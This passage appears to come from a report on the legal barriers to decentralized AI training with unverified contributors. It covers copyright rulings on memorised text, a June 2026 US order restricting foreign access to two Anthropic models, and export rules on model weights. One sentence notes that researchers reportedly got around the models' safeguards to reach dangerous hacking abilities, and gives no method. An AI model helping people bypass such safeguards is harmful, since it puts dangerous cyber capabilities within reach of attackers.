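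These objections apply mainly to data parallelism, because in the other two arrangements the developer can keep its pre-training text on its own machines, except for any text the model has memorised. A court in Munich ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as copies, while the High Court in London had ruled a week earlier that the weights of an image generator were not infringing copies. If the Munich view prevails, sending out weights could count as distributing the texts memorised in them. Developers could respond by using only public-domain or openly licensed text in a shared run, so copyright doesn't rule out unverified contributors altogether.

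### Orders restricting foreign access

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access to two frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government reportedly acted after learning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards to reach dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

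On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also ended the requirement for "deemed" exports (the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

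Lawyers doubt that the department had the power to issue the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls its breadth unprecedented, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports similar concerns. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

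The organiser of a shared run could not rely on most of this doubt. Anthropic's customers only sent requests to a model that stayed on machines Anthropic had chosen. A contributor to a data-parallel run receives the weights themselves, and sending those weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export. The government would still have to show that the weights were controlled technology, which the order did not settle.

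An earlier rule, introduced by the Commerce Department in January 2025, applied directly to weights. It set a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the department would normally refuse licences except for a list of allied countries. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. It would not have covered Covenant-72B, which was trained with about 1/200 of the threshold computing and has public weights. A closed model trained with a thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B, roughly the scale of a frontier run in Epoch AI's comparison, would have been well over the threshold.

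Neither measure restricts foreign access today, so neither explains why frontier developers had already refused unverified contributors for years. But the June order shows that the government can demand nationality checks with almost no warning. If Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, the organiser of a permissionless run, who knows only cryptographic addresses, couldn't do so at all. The organiser would have to stop the run and could not recall the copies that contributors had already downloaded.

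A developer could try to avoid export rules by publishing the weights, because those rules generally exempt information that anyone may freely pass on. But publication would destroy any trade secret in the weights. If the developer instead required contributors to keep the weights secret, it could argue that they were still a trade secret, but the exemption would no longer apply. Under any future export control on weights, the developer would then need to know where each contributor was and, in some cases, their nationality.
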